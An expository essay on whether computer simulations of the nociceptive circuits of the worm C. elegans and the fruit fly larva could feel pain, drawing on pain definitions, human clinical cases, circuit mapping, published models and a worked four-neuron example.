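# Could Simulating Nociceptive Circuits Produce Pain? The Worm and Fly Larva as Test Cases

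## Nociception, pain and the two simulated animals

Nociception is the detection and processing of harmful or threatening stimuli by a nervous system. Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind that goes with injury. In a healthy, awake person the two usually occur together, but nociception can occur without pain, and it occurs in animals so simple that biologists disagree about whether they feel anything. Two of these animals, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the larva of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, escape from heat, pressure and corrosive chemicals using circuits that researchers have traced neuron by neuron. Researchers have also simulated parts of these circuits with computer programs that calculate, moment by moment, how active each neuron would be and what the animal would do as a result. These simulations make an old question in the philosophy of mind concrete.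 If worms do feel pain, and a program reproduced everything that goes on in a worm when a hot needle touches it, would the program be in pain, or would it only describe a worm in pain?

### Definitions

The most widely used definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose wording the World Health Organization has also adopted. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) defines pain as an "unpleasant" experience, both sensory and emotional, of the kind that people have when something injures their tissues or threatens to. IASP's original 1979 definition ended with experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to require speech. The task force that revised it wanted a definition that would also cover newborn babies and animals, which cannot describe their experiences.

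One of the definition's six notes states that pain and nociception are different phenomena and that "pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". The firing of nociceptors, the sensory neurons that respond to stimuli strong enough to damage tissue, is therefore not enough on its own to infer pain. An earlier draft, which IASP put out for comment in 2019, made a stronger claim about what pain is, that the experience "cannot be reduced to" activity in sensory pathways. The difference matters for a simulated circuit because the final note leaves open whether pain consists in some larger pattern of neural activity, which a program might then copy.

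The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, had complained that the 1979 definition confused being in pain with how an observer can tell that someone is in pain. The confusion does little harm when the subject is an adult who can talk. But a worm shows plenty of behaviour and can't say whether it is in pain, and a program can be written to print any report its programmers choose.

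IASP defines nociception as the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli. According to *Nociception versus Pain*, a short guide from the University of California, San Francisco, this process may cause a withdrawal movement or a rise in blood pressure, and it need not cause any sensation of pain. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, define nociception as an unconscious process, and Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, likewise reserve the word for processing that is not felt. The broader definition is more convenient here because it lets us ask whether feeling accompanies a given process in a person or a larva.

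Valence is how good or bad a state is for the one in it. The IASP definition of pain includes negative valence by calling pain "unpleasant." According to the note to the 1979 version, a pricking sensation that is not unpleasant is therefore not pain.

### Where pain and nociception separate in people

A withdrawal reflex doesn't require the brain, because nerve fibres carry the signal from the skin to the spinal cord, where neurons pass it to the motor neurons that make the limb pull back. In an intact person the signal also travels up to the brain, and the person feels pain at about the time the limb moves. The thresholds for the reflex and for pain are so close that, according to *Assessing signs of central sensitization*, some researchers have used one component of the leg's flexion reflex as an "objective" measure of pain.

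People with spinal cord injuries can show withdrawal reflexes without feeling pain. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023) aimed brief pulses of laser heat at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 people without. They recorded the activity of two lower leg muscles and asked participants to rate each pulse from 0 (no pain) to 100. Six of the injured participants had complete injuries, which cut off sensation as well as movement, and all six rated the pulses at zero. Between 70 and 77 per cent of the injured group showed reflexes. Franz and colleagues do not report the reflexes of the six separately, but the other nine make up only 60 per cent of the group, so some of the six must have shown reflexes. The injured group had more frequent and far stronger reflexes than the uninjured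 group but reported less pain. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the experimenters chose laser energies that seldom provoke reflexes in healthy people.

Nineteenth-century physiologists had disagreed about the same dissociation. Key and colleagues recount how Eduard Pflüger watched headless frogs move restlessly and hide a foot he had pulled. He concluded that the frogs felt discomfort, and that pain must therefore arise below the cut. Friedrich Goltz, who removed the forebrains of frogs, concluded more cautiously that an animal that does not react to a stimulus probably does not feel it, but that one that reacts may or may not. The results from people with spinal injuries favour Goltz's view. They do not strictly refute Pflüger's, because a person could not report a feeling that was confined to the lower spinal cord and never reached the brain. Hardly anyone now takes that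 possibility seriously for the human cord, but it is harder to dismiss in an animal whose whole nervous system is smaller than a short stretch of that cord.

Under general anaesthesia, a patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise when the surgeon cuts, which UCSF classes as nociception without pain. Pain can also occur without nociception, as it does in some people after a stroke.

Pain asymbolia follows damage to the brain, often in or near the insula, a region of cortex folded inside the side of the brain. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of cases since then at about 30. The patients notice a pinprick or a hard pinch, and many call it painful, but they do not pull away. Some laugh, or hold out the other hand for more. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*,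 quote a patient from 1937 who said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

In the most careful study, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) examined six patients whose perception of pain seemed normal. Three of them were tested with electric current and first called it painful at an average of 5.1 milliamperes, compared with 3.9 for five control subjects, a difference that Berthier and his co-workers did not consider significant. The range between the current that first hurt and the current they could no longer bear was over 600 per cent greater than in the controls. Gerrans (2024) notes in *Pain suffering and the self* that the six patients also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. If that observation is right, animals learn what to avoid partly because pain feels bad.

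Researchers disagree about what these patients feel. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought they had real pain without its painfulness, which would mean that ordinary pain has separable sensory and unpleasant parts. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, agrees that they feel pain but argues that they no longer care about the integrity of their bodies, so their pains do not motivate them. Griffith and Kind doubt that it is pain at all. Schilder and Stengel's first patient did not say that it hurt until they asked her, and then she wondered whether the trouble was in her heart. In a 1948 study, two patients denied any hurt even when the needle drew blood. Many of the patients also had aphasia, a language disorder, so their choice of words is poor evidence of what they felt.

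Not every patient had aphasia, though, and people whose sensations have changed radically might well describe them inconsistently. The anatomical evidence is weak too. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, the lesions of the 1988 patients often extended beyond the insula, and nobody has replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage.

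Asymbolia is therefore weak evidence that pain divides into parts. It does show that a person can detect a noxious stimulus, and sometimes judge its strength, without the usual reaction. Under the IASP definition, a state that isn't unpleasant is not pain, even if the patient calls it pain. By the same definition, a program that registered where and how badly a simulated body was damaged would also have to experience the damage as unpleasant to count as being in pain.

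### The worm and the larva

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and lives in soil and rotting plants. The adult hermaphrodite, the form that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons, and the number hardly varies between individuals. It was the first animal for which biologists made a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them.

Counts for the fly larva differ more. Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama (2023), in *Nociception in fruit fly larvae*, give roughly 15,000 neurons for the central nervous system, which consists of the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the larva's counterpart of a spinal cord. Other publications give about 10,000 for the larval nervous system. Both are round estimates for the whole system, whereas 3,016 is a direct count of the neurons in the brain of one six-hour-old female. Dattaro, in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals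 to Movement*, reports this count along with 548,000 synapses, which the research team traced through nearly 5,000 ultra-thin slices in a five-year project. Her article at one point describes these as the neurons of the central nervous system, but the map leaves out most of the nerve cord. The larva's main nociceptors, which spread their branches under the skin, send their signals to the cord first, so a simulation built from the brain map alone would lack the part of the escape circuit that receives those signals.

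The most obvious reason for choosing these animals is their small size, which makes a complete simulation of their few hundred or few thousand neurons at least conceivable. Experimenters can also intervene in them very precisely. In the larva, they can make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off to check whether a neuron that looks important on the map is needed for the behaviour. When they silence the nociceptors just mentioned, the larva responds poorly to noxious heat, pressure and chemicals. The natural behaviour is also easy to recognize, because a larva rolls sideways like a corkscrew when a parasitic wasp attacks it.

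These animals also share some of their molecular machinery with mammals. Boivin and colleagues list several ion channels, proteins that let charged particles into a cell, that are involved in nociception in both flies and mammals. In people, a change to a single amino acid in one of these channels causes a rare inherited syndrome of painful episodes. The shared channels make the larva useful for medicine, but they don't show whether it feels pain, because they belong to nociceptors, and nociceptors still work below the cut in a person with a severed spinal cord who can't feel an injury there. Boivin and colleagues write that it will remain difficult to say whether pain and nociception occur separately in animals until there is a way to assess animals' subjective pain.

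### Three claims and three kinds of model

The claim that a simulation "reproduces" an animal's response to injury can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the model behaves as an injured animal does. For instance, when its head is heated, the simulated worm backs away at the right speed and after the right delay. A table of stimuli and responses could meet this standard without containing anything that resembles a neuron.

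A stronger claim is that the model carries out nociception. For this to be true, the inner steps must match as well, with simulated nociceptors responding to the harmful stimulus and passing a signal through the right intermediate cells. One could still object that such a program only calculates how a worm performs nociception, because nociception concerns damage to tissue and a program on a desktop computer has no tissue. Its "heat" is a number the experimenter typed in. This objection is weaker if the simulated circuit controls a robot with heat sensors and parts that heat can ruin.

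The strongest claim is that the model feels pain. This does not follow from the other two. After a complete spinal injury, a leg below the injury can still jerk away, showing the behaviour and carrying out nociception, while the person feels nothing in it. Missing behaviour would not rule out pain either, since paralysed people can be in pain.

Models also differ in how much of the animal they include, and it helps to separate three kinds. A circuit model simulates only the nociceptive pathway, which consists of the nociceptors, the motor neurons, and the neurons between them, called interneurons. Its input is the strength of a stimulus, and its output is an escape movement or the neural command for one. The connectome shows which cells connect, but it does not by itself show how strong each connection is in the living animal, so the modeller must estimate many values from recordings or adjust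 them until the output looks right. Marta Zlatic, who led the mapping of the larval brain, says the map provides "structural candidates" for the computations that neurons perform.

A plastic circuit model changes with experience. After a simulated injury, its neurons respond more strongly or to weaker stimuli, which is called sensitization. It can also learn to avoid a smell that came before a burn. To do this, the model needs variables that keep a trace of past events, rules for how those events alter the connections, and inputs that a simple escape circuit doesn't need, such as the smell.

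A whole-animal emulation simulates the full nervous system, the body and its surroundings. A worm emulation would include all 302 neurons, the muscles and the mechanics of crawling, and a larva emulation would include the nerve cord as well as the brain. In a less complete model, the response to injury can't compete with hunger or change what the animal does an hour later unless the modeller adds those effects by hand. The human cases suggest why scale may matter. The isolated spinal cord is a working nociceptive circuit, but nearly everyone agrees that it feels nothing, so a model that reproduces only the equivalent of a reflex corresponds to the part of the human system least likely to produce pain.

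Whether any of these models could feel what an injured worm or larva feels depends on two further questions. The first is whether the animal itself feels pain, because if a worm feels nothing, there is no reason to expect a perfect copy of it to feel anything. Researchers disagree about insects. Crump and colleagues think that at least some species might plausibly feel pain, while Key and colleagues argue that the fly's brain lacks the connections that feeling requires, though they present this as support for a null hypothesis, not as proof. The second question is whether a simulation can realize the animal's states, meaning actually have them rather than only describe or predict them. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of, have reason to say that a faithful enough simulation can. Their opponents hold that the animal's physical make-up matters too.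 The two questions are independent, since someone could believe that larvae suffer but no program ever will, or that a program could have all of a larva's states but larvae feel nothing.

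## How a worm avoids harm, and what its simulations compute

A worm that crawls into a drop of detergent stops, backs up for about two body bends, turns, and crawls off in another direction. Biologists have identified most of the neurons involved, so this response is a good example for showing what a simulation of nociception consists of.

### From the nose to the muscles

The worm detects many harmful chemicals with two neurons called ASH, one on each side of the head, with endings exposed at the tip of the nose. Krzyzanowski, Woldemariam and colleagues (2016), in *Aversive Behavior in the Nematode C. elegans Is Modulated by cGMP*, call them the worm's primary nociceptors. They respond to substances as different as the detergent SDS, bitter quinine, copper, and glycerol concentrated enough to draw water out of the body. These stimuli open ion channels in ASH, which raises the voltage inside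 the cell and makes it release more of the neurotransmitter glutamate onto the neurons it contacts. In most worm neurons, voltage changes gradually, without the all-or-none spikes of human neurons, and output follows voltage, so a modeller can roughly describe each of these neurons by one changing number.

ASH signals four pairs of interneurons. Biologists call these command interneurons because activating the right ones can start a whole behaviour. Two of the pairs, AVA and AVD, drive backward movement by exciting the A-type motor neurons, which make the body muscles contract in a wave from tail to head. The other two, AVB and PVC, drive forward movement by exciting the B-type motor neurons, which make the muscles contract from head to tail. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also includes the interneurons AIB, AVE and RIM in the backward circuit, and counts 24 neurons in the forward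 one.

In *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, Choe, Hall and colleagues (2026) activated ASH with light and recorded these cells using a protein that glows more brightly as calcium enters a cell, the usual stand-in for neural activity. AVA and AVD became more active, AVB became less active, and PVC hardly responded. A reversal therefore involves both more activity in the backward neurons and less in the forward neuron AVB. Activating ASH with light also makes a freely moving worm back up with no chemical present.

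To measure avoidance, an experimenter puts a drop of the chemical near the tail of a worm that is crawling forward and notes whether the worm reverses within four seconds. The avoidance index is the fraction of ten drops, given at least two minutes apart, that produce a reversal. It measures how readily the worm starts to back away. Choe and colleagues separately measured how long the worm keeps backing away by counting body bends.

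Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that an enzyme working in other neurons makes the nociceptor ASH less responsive. They traced the effect to a small signalling molecule, cGMP, and a network of gap junctions, which are channels that let current and small molecules pass between cells. Circuit models usually treat a gap junction as an electrical resistor, so they leave out the molecules that reduce ASH's response in a living worm.

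### The tap-withdrawal circuit

Worms also back up when somebody taps their dish. Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out much of the circuit behind this in 1985, in a paper that OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* describes as the discovery of the gentle-touch circuit. They killed individual neurons with a laser and tested which touches the worm still responded to. Two ALM neurons and one AVM neuron sense gentle touch on the front half of the body, and two PLM neurons sense it on the rear half. A touch on the front excites AVD and AVA and inhibits the forward neurons, so the worm backs up. A touch on the rear does the opposite. A tap on the dish activates both groups at once, but in adults the front group usually has the stronger effect.

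The connectome shows which of these cells connect to each other, but not whether each synapse is excitatory or inhibitory. In 1996, Stephen Wicks, Chris Roehrig and Catharine Rankin used a simulation to work this out. They deleted from the model the neurons that earlier experiments had killed in living worms, then looked for the combination of excitatory and inhibitory connections that made the model respond to a tap as those worms had. Later modellers have used much the same method.

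A tap on the dish doesn't injure a worm, yet the same command interneurons, including AVA, drive its retreat from both a tap and detergent. Activity in AVA alone therefore can't be a sign of pain. If a worm feels something when detergent reaches its nose that it doesn't feel when someone taps the dish, the difference must lie in the sensory neurons, in the strength or duration of the activity, or outside these two circuits.

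### Same neurons, different wiring

Male worms have about 85 more neurons than hermaphrodites. Both sexes have ASH and the four pairs of command interneurons, but these neurons are connected differently. According to Ewe (2021), in *Sex-specific topology of the nociceptive circuit shapes dimorphic behavior in C. elegans*, ASH makes chemical synapses onto AVA and AVB only in hermaphrodites. Pechuk, Goldman and colleagues (2022) used this difference to study how much of an animal's avoidance depends on its wiring, in *Reprogramming the topology of the nociceptive circuit in C. elegans*.

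Both sexes avoided SDS, glycerol, quinine and copper at high concentrations, but hermaphrodites responded to weaker doses. The team found no cause in ASH, which had similar receptors, calcium signals and glutamate release in the two sexes. AVA responded more strongly and for longer in hermaphrodites.

The simulation contained ASH, the four command interneurons and the two classes of motor neuron, with each left-right pair merged into one cell. The wiring came from the connectomes of the two sexes. Nobody had measured most of the other quantities, such as the strength of a synapse per contact or how fast charge leaks out of a cell, so the team tried a grid of realistic values for them. Choe and colleagues, who later reused the model, put the number of combinations at 15,647,317. Of these, 667 satisfied the behavioural and physiological requirements in both sexes. Goldman (2022), in *Sex-specific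 network topology of the nociceptive circuit shapes dimorphic behavior*, reports that in these sets, switching from hermaphrodite to male wiring changed the simulated avoidance from the hermaphrodite pattern to the male one, even though the cell properties stayed the same.

The team then searched the model for small wiring changes that would switch one sex's behaviour to the other's, and made such changes in living worms. In one experiment they switched on a sex-determining gene to give males' sensory neurons a hermaphrodite identity. Synapses formed from ASH to AVA, and the males avoided harmful chemicals as hermaphrodites do. But this altered most of the sensory neurons with cilia, so something other than the new synapses might have changed the behaviour. In a cleaner experiment, they joined ASH to AVA in males with an artificial gap junction made from a mammalian protein, and these males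 avoided glycerol as hermaphrodites do. Giving hermaphrodites a male nervous system had very little effect, and Goldman reports that the simulated hermaphrodite network was also more robust to changes.

When the experimenters activated ASH with light, the rewired males, which had hermaphrodite-like sensory neurons, were worse than ordinary males at reaching a mate. Without the light-sensitive channel's cofactor, they found mates as well as ordinary males did, so their sense of smell for mates was intact. Meital Oren-Suissa, whose laboratory ran the study, told Ewe that the interneurons probably combine attractive and repulsive signals and that the stronger input determines the worm's behavior.

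These results are good evidence that the model captures part of how wiring controls the start of a reversal, but they don't show that it captures everything that matters, even for behaviour. In one of the team's meeting abstracts on WormBase (2021), a public database of worm research, stricter requirements suggested either that the connections were not all excitatory, contrary to the common assumption, or that inhibitory neurons outside the model played an important part. *Male Caenorhabditis elegans optimizes avoidance behavior against acute and chronic stress* (2025) describes another sex difference in avoidance, which arises downstream of the interneuron AIB and could not be explained by the known chemical and electrical synapses.

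Choe and colleagues tried the 667 sets on a third version of the circuit. A young worm short of food can enter a dormant stage called the dauer, whose nociceptive circuit has extra gap junctions. Because the dauer map lacks the motor neurons, the team used the adult's connections to them. With dauer wiring, 193 of the sets still met the requirements. After the team widened the range of one membrane property, the simulated dauers started reversals much as adults do. Real dauers did too, although they needed stronger detergent.

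The duration of the reversals did change, with adults backing up for about two body bends and dauers for about one. When Choe and colleagues gave adult worms an artificial gap junction between AVB and AVD, which only dauers normally have, the adults' reversals became as short as the dauers'. A junction between ASH and AVD also shortened them, but one between ASH and AVA did not.

Worms can therefore have the same avoidance index while their neurons behave differently. This matters to anyone who thinks that how bad a state feels depends on the neural activity and not on the movement it causes. All 667 successful sets avoid harm equally well by the modellers' requirements, but they differ in their strengths and leakiness. The fit does not determine the real worm's values, nor could it show which patterns of activity were painful if only some were. The question has some practical importance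 because Goldman (2022) made the program public in *Pechuk et al (2022) code*, so anyone can run it.

In a talk about the study, Pechuk (2022) described hermaphrodites as having "a lower pain threshold than males", and the same phrase is in a WormBase abstract. But the experimenters measured the concentration or light intensity at which worms reversed, which is a threshold for nociceptive behaviour. The sexes could differ in this threshold and still feel the same amount of pain, or none.

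### Whole-worm models

Pechuk's model ends with the activity of two classes of motor neuron and has no body. For avoidance, the most developed model with a body is modWorm, described in Kim's (2025) University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*. It combines the complete connectome with modules for the neurons, muscles and body. Simulated motor neurons tighten simulated muscles along a body represented as a flexible rod in fluid, and the rod's bending feeds back into the neurons. The basic version takes each connection's size from the connectome and its electrical properties from the connection's type, rather than tuning connections individually.

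To simulate a gentle touch, the modellers inject current into the touch neurons. Current in ALM and AVM moves the body backward, and current in PLM moves it forward. To simulate harsh touch, which is closer to injury, they inject current into other neurons, including FLP at the front and PVD at the rear. They compared the direction of movement with that of living worms, then deleted neurons that experimenters had killed in real animals, and the results largely agreed. But in tests without feedback from the body, steady current into sensory neurons alone made the simulated worm bend rhythmically without travelling in a definite direction. The modellers had to stimulate command interneurons too, which replaced part of what a living worm's circuit would have done.

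Kim also produced avoidance and turning by stimulating the model at chosen moments while it moved. An extension, mod-SenseWorm, adds an environment, so the simulated worm's movement changes what it senses next. When Kim used it to study responses to oxygen, it reproduced the avoidance that real worms show in experiments when oxygen levels rise.

OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, has built separate tools for simulating the worm's nervous system and its body, which is made of simulated particles in fluid. Its best-known demonstrations show the body crawling or swimming, not escaping harm. The *Master Reference List* includes the work of Chalfie and Wicks on touch. It also describes plans to compare the simulation with electrical recordings from single cells, calcium imaging of the whole brain, and a database of how normal and mutant worms move.

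BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from Mengdi Zhao and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere, is more detailed in a different respect. It represents 136 neurons, many with branches and several kinds of ion channel, and its designers adjusted the connections until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in recordings from living worms. In a virtual fluid, the simulated worm zigzags toward food. This is attraction, so we can learn little about nociception from the model, however realistic its neurons are.

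Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, write that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the worm's whole brain, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours. That still seems true of avoidance. The models reproduce directions, turns and the effects of some lesions, but the evidence that their internal activity matches a fleeing worm's is much weaker.

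### A four-neuron worm worked by hand

A common starting point for such models is the rate equation

τ dV/dt = −V + (weighted inputs) + stimulus

Here V is a neuron's activity relative to a baseline, and the time constant τ sets how quickly that activity changes. Each input is another neuron's activity multiplied by a weight, which is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. The −V term is a leak that returns the activity to zero when the neuron receives no input. Choe and colleagues used a similar equation, with separate fast and leaky inputs, to predict the activity of AVB. It explained 81 per cent of the variation in the average recording, and 60 per cent after they removed the gap junction with AVD and refitted the rest.

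This example circuit has four neurons, and its numbers are invented. S is a sensory neuron, like ASH. B is a backward command neuron, F is a forward command neuron, and M stands for the motor output. The worm crawls forward when M is above zero and reverses when M is below zero.

- τ dS/dt = −S + stimulus
- τ dB/dt = −B + 1 × S
- τ dF/dt = −F + 4 − 0.5 × B
- τ dM/dt = −M + F − B

The constant 4 keeps the worm crawling when nothing disturbs it. Before the stimulus, S and B are 0 and F and M are 4. Let τ be 100 milliseconds and the time step 50 milliseconds. Each new value is the average of the neuron's old value and its total input at the previous step. At time zero, detergent with a strength of 4 arrives and stays.

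| Time (ms) | S | B | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 150 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.38 | 2.63 |
| 250 | 3.88 | 3.25 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 300 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 2.69 | 0.69 |
| 350 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 2.45 | −0.09 |

In the last row, for example, M is halfway between its old value, 0.69, and its input, 2.69 − 3.56, or about −0.88. That puts M just below zero, so the worm reverses. With smaller, more accurate time steps, the reversal comes at about 380 milliseconds. If the detergent stays, M settles at −2. If someone removes it, all four numbers return to their starting values and the worm crawls forward again.

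If the weight from S to B is halved to 0.5, the same detergent lowers M only to 1, so the worm slows but keeps going forward. Doubling the detergent to 8 makes this worm reverse too, at the same step as before. The toy circuit reproduces the pattern that Pechuk and colleagues saw in the two sexes, where both avoid strong stimuli but only one avoids weak ones. Research models add many details, such as chemical synapses whose effect levels off and gap junctions whose current depends on the voltage difference between two cells, but their programs also update a list of numbers step by step.

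Nothing in this arithmetic seems like it could be unpleasant. M is negative because the example counts forward as positive, not because it has negative valence. With the opposite convention, the reversal would be a positive number. S grows with the strength of the detergent, but a thermometer's reading also grows with heat. Nothing in the equations makes the stimulus harmful, either. If "detergent" became "smell of food" and a value of M below zero meant "stop and eat", the numbers in the table would be the same.

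This argument is weaker than it seems, because failing to find a feeling among a system's components doesn't show that the system has none. Someone who inspected the voltages in a living worm, or in a person with a burned hand, wouldn't see unpleasantness there either.

A functionalist would look instead at what the whole state does for the animal, and the toy circuit does very badly on that test. Pain in people drives them away from its cause, helps them learn, holds their attention and competes with their other motives. The four-neuron worm only reverses, and it responds to a second drop of detergent exactly as it did to the first. Living worms can become more sensitive after harm, learn to avoid smells that came with it, and weigh danger against food. A functionalist can therefore deny that the toy circuit, or Pechuk's larger one, is in pain.

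### The worm's circuit in a robot

Engineers have relabelled the tap-withdrawal circuit in this way. Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani, Radu Grosu and colleagues kept its wiring and used a search algorithm to adjust the properties of its neurons and synapses until it performed a different task. In *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner* (2020) they report using it for several simulated control problems and for parking a real wheeled robot. The neurons that respond to touch in a worm receive measurements from the task, and the outputs that would move a worm forward or backward drive the machine. The circuit did about as well as conventional neural networks, and sometimes better, with far fewer connections.

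The related 2020 paper *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* is easy to confuse with this work. Its network of 19 control neurons and 253 synapses steered a car along a road. The designers borrowed the worm's general arrangement of sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons but did not copy the tap-withdrawal circuit.

The parking robot is a problem for the view that the wiring of an escape circuit suffices for pain. The robot has that wiring, so on this view it should be capable of pain while it parks, though nothing is injuring it and its task has nothing to do with injury. One reply is that the tap-withdrawal circuit responds to harmless vibration and was never a pain circuit. That is a fair point about this robot, but an engineer could retrain the ASH circuit in the same way.

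A defender could more promisingly reply that the strengths of the connections matter too, and that the engineers changed them. But then the wiring alone is not enough, and the defender must say which strengths qualify and whether all 667 of Pechuk's sets do. A defender could also require that the inputs come from damage to a body that the circuit helps to protect. This excludes the parking robot and even a perfect copy of the nociceptive circuit, unless the copy has a body at risk.

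The robot has only a small part of the worm's wiring, so it doesn't test the view that only the wiring of the whole nervous system suffices for pain. But even the complete wiring does not determine the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm's list summarizes a 2013 review by Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder with the words "connection topology is necessary but not sufficient" for explaining brain function. The same list includes a count of 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act without a synapse, and their receptors. Two worms with identical wiring could differ in these signals and respond differently to the same drop of detergent.

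## How a fly larva escapes injury, and how far it has been simulated

When a parasitic wasp pushes its egg-laying organ against a fly larva's skin, the larva bends into a C shape, rolls sideways and then crawls away faster than usual. Rolling is its fastest way of moving, and presumably the most tiring. Larvae mostly reserve it for severe threats, such as intense heat or a wasp, and respond to milder ones by crawling faster or turning. A simulated larva would therefore have to choose between several responses and carry out the steps of the chosen one in the right order.

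### From the skin to the rolling command

The larva's main nociceptors are the class IV neurons, whose branches together cover the whole skin. *Nociceptive interneurons control modular motor pathways to promote escape behavior in Drosophila* (Burgos, Honjo and colleagues, 2018) cites recordings in which these neurons fire once the temperature passes about 38 °C. Each neuron sends an axon into the ventral nerve cord, where it ends close to the midline on the belly side. The axons of the chordotonal neurons, which sense vibration, end right beside them. A wasp can stimulate the chordotonal neurons with its beating wings and the class IV neurons with its sting.

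Most of what we know about the next steps comes from *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila* (Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2015). From electron microscope images of one segment of the nerve cord, the team reconstructed 301 neurons that receive synapses from class IV nociceptors or vibration-sensing chordotonal neurons. Only two types, Basin-2 and Basin-4, reliably received more than five synapses from each of the two senses. They belong to a group of four interneuron types named for their basin-shaped branches. The other two, Basin-1 and Basin-3, receive many synapses from the chordotonal neurons and almost none from the nociceptors.

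The shortest route from the Basins to the command neurons for rolling runs through two more types of interneuron, A05q and A23g. The command neurons are a single pair in the thorax, which Ohyama and colleagues named Goro, after a Japanese word for rolling. Goro's axons run through the part of the nerve cord that controls movement, but the 2015 map does not trace the path from there to the motor neurons and muscles.

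Calcium imaging confirmed several of these links. Activating the Basins excited A05q, and activating A05q excited Goro. The evidence for A23g is only anatomical, and the team's diagram marks some connections in the circuit as having unknown sign, meaning they could excite or inhibit.

### Switching the neurons on

Ohyama and colleagues gave the class IV neurons an extra ion channel that opens in mild warmth. Heating the plate to 30 or 32 °C activated these nociceptors, although ordinary larvae do not roll at these temperatures. A loudspeaker supplied the vibration. The team filmed 15 to 50 larvae at a time and counted how many rolled at least once in the next 15 seconds.

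Vibration alone made larvae crawl faster but caused essentially no rolling. Activating the nociceptors alone made relatively few larvae roll. The two together produced more rolling than the sum of their separate effects, and strengthening either one increased rolling further. Silencing the chordotonal neurons reduced rolling, so the larvae were sensing the vibration through those neurons and not through their nociceptors. Basin-4's calcium response to the combined stimulus was also larger than the sum of its responses to each stimulus alone.

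The team found the Basins and Goro by screening 586 fly lines, each with the warmth-sensitive channel in only a few types of neuron. Activating Basin-4 as strongly as they could made 45 per cent of larvae roll. Activating Basin-1 as well raised this to 70 per cent, even though Basin-1 receives almost no nociceptive input and does not cause rolling alone. Activating only the two Goro neurons made 76 per cent roll. In another fly line, which had less of the channel in Goro, only 36 per cent rolled, so these percentages depend on the method as well as on the neuron.

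The larvae's behaviour also depended on where in the circuit activity began. When the experimenters activated Basin-4 with light, larvae rolled and then crawled quickly. When they activated Goro, larvae rolled but did not then crawl quickly. Ohyama and colleagues therefore call Goro "command-like" for rolling alone.

These experiments weaken the objection that a program can't carry out nociception because it has no tissue to damage. The warmed larvae had no damaged tissue, yet their response still seems to be nociception, though artificially triggered. The experimenters opened a channel that those cells do not normally have, much as a modeller injects current into a simulated neuron. Requiring a body that the nociceptors normally protect is more defensible than requiring actual damage every time.

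The Goro experiment also separates the escape movement from the processing that normally comes before it. Switching on two neurons in a larva's thorax can make it roll when nothing has happened to its skin. Even if larvae can feel pain, there is little reason to think that a larva made to roll this way feels any.

### The route through the brain

The Basins also send signals to the brain through other neurons. Ohyama and colleagues identified 31 pairs of neurons that receive direct input from the Basins, including ten types that ascend to the brain. The best studied are the three pairs of A00c neurons, which collect signals from several segments of the body. They excite brain neurons, which pass the signal to other neurons whose axons descend and contact Goro. Goro therefore receives local information through the nerve cord and, by this longer route through the brain, information from the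 whole body.

To test whether Goro needs the brain, the team dissected out the nervous system, removed the brain lobes and activated the Basins. Goro responded about as strongly as before, with no significant difference. This looks like the human withdrawal reflex, but the comparison is imperfect because an isolated nervous system can't roll, so the experimenters measured calcium in Goro instead of movement.

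The long route affects behaviour in whole larvae. Silencing A00c reduced rolling in response to vibration combined with nociceptor activation. Activating A00c along with Basin-4 produced more rolling than activating Basin-4 alone, but activating only A00c just made larvae crawl slightly faster.

A simulation could leave out the brain and still reproduce rolling, with some loss of sensitivity. But it would be a poor test of whether simulation can produce pain, because if larvae resemble people in this respect, any feeling would depend on the route to the brain.

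### Bending without rolling

A larva has to bend before it can roll, and another group of neurons controls the bending. Burgos and colleagues named them Down-and-Back neurons, after the path their branches take through the nerve cord. They receive 45.5 per cent of their input from class IV nociceptors and most of the rest from other sensory neurons, including some that respond to gentle touch. When the team heated the body wall of partly dissected larvae, the Down-and-Back neurons began to respond at 39 °C, and their response levelled off at about 42 °C. Silencing the class IV neurons cut this response by 68 per cent.

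The team used light at four intensities to activate either the nociceptors or the Down-and-Back neurons. Activating the nociceptors made larvae bend and roll within about a second at every intensity. Activating the Down-and-Back neurons with dim light produced long-lasting bends, and only the two brightest intensities led to rolling, several seconds later.

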